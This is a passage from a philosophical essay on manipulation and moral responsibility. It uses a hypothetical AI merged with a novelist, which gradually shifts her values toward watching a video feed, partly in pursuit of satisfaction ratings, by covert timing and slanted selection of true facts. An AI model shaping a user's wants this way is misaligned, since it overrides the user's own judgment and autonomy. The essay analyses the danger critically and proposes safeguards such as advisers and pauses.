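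Alfred Mele, by contrast, argues that there is a relevant difference, and that it lies in the person's history. Cyr's *Review of Alfred Mele's Manipulated Agents* retells Mele's story of Sally, who was petty and somewhat cruel as a teenager and worked hard to become one of the kindest people on Earth. One night psychologists replace her values with a killer's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour. The desire surprises her, but on reflection she finds that it fits her values perfectly, and she acts on it. Sally meets Frankfurt's conditions, but Mele judges that she isn't responsible.

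The implanted values can be good ones. Mele also imagines Art, who spent years making himself generous, and Bart, a selfish man who received a copy of Art's values overnight. The next morning, each helps a homeless child. On Frankfurt's view, if one acts freely, so does the other, and Mele thinks this is a mistake.

Cyr (2019), *Manipulation and Moral Responsibility*, describes a student, Beth, whose case is closer to the novelist's. Her professor wants her to give up her hobbies and friends for her studies. When he fails to persuade her, he has neuroscientists secretly make her care more about school. Beth is surprised to find that she would rather study than go on a camping trip she had planned. She considers the reasons on both sides and stays home. Her deliberation is sound, except that someone else decided how much weight she would give each reason.

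In his 2025 paper, Mele says a person isn't responsible for an action if four conditions hold: (1) her long-standing values ruled out even wanting to do such a thing; (2) she was responsible for having those values; (3) very recent manipulation that she didn't consent to and isn't to blame for suddenly and radically changed them; and (4) the change left her either unable to do otherwise or able to do otherwise only because of values the manipulators gave her.

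The novelist in the original example doesn't meet these conditions. Her old values never ruled out watching videos, and a change over eighteen months isn't sudden. An AI could avoid Mele's principle just by changing people's values slowly. But Mele doesn't claim that everyone outside the principle is responsible. He describes Mike, a badly behaved little boy who wakes up with a nicer boy's values and is kind to a playmate. Mike was too young to be responsible for his old values, so the principle doesn't cover him. Mele is still strongly disinclined to give him credit, because other people implanted the new values without his consent and he would have had no chance of being kind without them. The novelist didn't consent either, and she would probably still be writing without the AI's influence.

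De Marco and Cyr call views like Mele's "bypassing" views, because such views depend on how an influence got around the person's own capacities. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* (2025) also separates the button from ordinary causes, on the grounds that direct manipulation damages a person's ability to act intentionally at all. Bypassing views help distinguish the two kinds of AI influence, since current delivered to the nucleus accumbens bypasses the novelist's reasoning but a true remark about book sales doesn't. Nobody has to intend the bypassing. In a variation on Sally's story, a freak electromagnetic storm makes the same changes to a woman named Natalie, who seems no more responsible than Sally. So a lack of intent would not excuse an AI that altered someone while pursuing good ratings.

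Bypassing views have more trouble with people who were designed from the start. Mele imagines a goddess, Diana, who creates a zygote knowing that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who performs a particular action thirty years later. Many people think Ernie isn't responsible for the action, but bypassing can't explain why, because Diana finished her work before he had any capacities to bypass. A child joined to an AI from infancy would be a milder case of the same kind, since the child would have no earlier ambition for the AI to overwrite and no earlier self who could have objected.

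### Open persuasion by a better reasoner

The AI in the original example used only conversation and a screen, so whether it wronged the novelist depends partly on what counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised in 2026) groups most definitions by whether they treat manipulation as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

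Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to covertly influence someone's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in their decision-making. An influence is covert if the person isn't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The well-timed videos fit this definition. One objection, given in the encyclopedia, is that the definition leaves out guilt trips and nagging, which people usually call manipulative even though they are hard to miss.

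Robert Noggle's 1996 account treats manipulation as trickery. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls it the most influential account but rejects it. On Noggle's view, a manipulator tries to make someone violate what the manipulator thinks are the norms for belief, desire or emotion. One example is a guilt trip in which a man tries to make his sister feel guiltier than he thinks she should. But the account depends heavily on the manipulator's opinions. An AI that was sincerely convinced the novelist should give up her book wouldn't be tricking her. If the AI had only learned what raises a satisfaction score, it might have no opinion on whether she should, and then it is hard to say which norm it was trying to make her violate.

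Now suppose the AI does everything openly. On the first of January it tells her that she would be happier without the novel and that it plans to spend the year persuading her. It says only true things, gives its sources, and stops whenever she asks. Because it doesn't trick or pressure her, this looks like ordinary rational persuasion by any of these definitions. It would be strange to call it manipulation just because the AI argues better than she does, since good teachers also argue better than their students.

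But the AI has still chosen which truths to tell her. The encyclopedia notes that selecting which accurate information to give someone might be manipulative, and that patients seem more willing to have an operation if the surgeon mentions a 90 per cent survival rate instead of a 10 per cent death rate. Some philosophers reply that a surgeon has to put it one way or the other, so there is nothing wrong with choosing deliberately. The encyclopedia answers that passengers on a packed subway train can't avoid bumping into each other, but it would still be wrong for a man to deliberately bump a rival for a job out of the door. An AI would have millions of true facts to choose from, and it might know how she would react to each.

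She also can't see why the AI's arguments work on her. She knows that it wants to persuade her, but not why it chose to mention a particular fact on a particular evening. Whether she could "easily become aware" of an influence depends on who is exerting it. She can see most of what makes a friend's argument persuasive, because she could have thought of it herself. If a superintelligence made the same argument, she might understand almost nothing of what makes it effective, even if the AI offered to explain.

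If the AI could instead have persuaded her to leave her job and write full time that January, using equally true statements, her decision reflects the side the AI took more than the merits of the case. Something similar happened in the experiments with American voters, who moved a little towards whichever candidate the AI argued for. A student with a brilliant teacher runs the same risk, but the student has other teachers and may one day catch up.

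Open persuasion by a far better reasoner can therefore escape the usual definitions of manipulation and still leave the AI deciding what a person wants. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposal for governing humanlike AI, describes a related danger, which it calls "stealth influence". This is pressure that works without false statements, through framing, the order of topics and a warm tone. A user hands over one small decision after another to the AI and stops consulting people who might disagree. The proposal concludes that her agreement isn't evidence of autonomy, and that regulators should look at how she reached the decision, including whether she had real alternatives, whether her reasons were her own and whether she could have disagreed.

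### Reviewing a want with the AI that shaped it

In a merger, the AI would supply much of the memory and reasoning the novelist would need to answer those questions, so it would help her decide whether it should have led her to the feed. Her review could fail even if the AI were honest. If it wrongly concluded last year that the novel was making her unhappy, it would probably draw the same conclusion from the same evidence this year.

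People without implants face a version of this problem, because they judge their upbringing with minds that their upbringing formed. But the novelist's mother stopped reading to her when she was nine, and the novelist has since met many people who think differently. Her mother also takes no part in her thinking during the review. Musk might answer that if the AI is part of her, she is only thinking things over, as everyone does. But the AI's training would still influence what that part of her concluded.

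She could ask an independent adviser. A friend couldn't follow all of the AI's arguments, but he wouldn't need to follow them to remind her that she used to cancel dinners to write. A second AI would be better at spotting a slanted selection of facts, though it might share the first one's faults if its makers trained it on similar data and ratings. Either adviser would have to reach her without going through her own AI. Regular meetings arranged in advance would also be safer, because a contented person has no reason to ask for help. The adviser could tell her that she had changed and perhaps how, but she would still have to judge, with her own AI's help, whether the change was good.

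Before the merger, while the AI hasn't yet influenced her, she could write down what she wants and leave the letter with a lawyer, so that her later wants can be checked against it. If the letter said only "I want to finish my novel", it would rule out welcome changes too. She could instead describe which kinds of change she would accept. She might write that she is willing to give up the book if she rereads it and thinks it is bad, but not if she has just been too tired to work on it. Her earlier self would then be answering Christman's question about how the want arose.

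The letter has limits too. She will read it with her new values, and it may embarrass her like a teenage diary. It also shouldn't bind her for ever. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), a paper on people's relationships with chatbots, examines whether users can revise a direction they gave an AI earlier. It warns that people can have the final say over whether to use an AI's output and still not control what the AI does. If the AI enforced the letter against her present wishes, she would lose control in a different way, so the letter is better used as evidence of what she used to want.

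The AI could also be required to change her only slowly, or only in ways she could undo. Slowness gives her friends time to notice, but it is also how the AI got past Christman's test and Mele's conditions, so it isn't much protection alone. Reversibility has better support. Mele imagines a woman, Mabel, who can immediately undo any mental change that manipulation produces in her. Cyr agrees that Mabel would plausibly be responsible for her actions whatever her history, since she has in a sense kept any change she hasn't undone.

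The novelist might have Mabel's power and never use it, because the AI has left her with no wish to go back. A compulsory pause would deal with this better than a switch she is free to ignore. For a few months each year, the AI could stop recommending videos and discussing her evenings, and an adviser could then ask her what she wanted. Mr. B. had a similar pause by accident whenever his stimulators ran down and he returned to the Rolling Stones. Most of the effect of a single persuasive conversation fades within months, so if her interest in the feed faded too, that would suggest the AI had been sustaining it. If her interest lasted, the result would be harder to interpret, since she might have come to love the feed or might only have a habit. A pause also can't restore what she has already lost, such as a publisher who has stopped waiting.

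These safeguards would work better together. The adviser could keep the letter and read it to her during the pause, when the AI wasn't there to comment. But each safeguard depends on keeping part of her life out of the AI's reach, and Musk hoped for a connection so close that she would regard the AI as herself.
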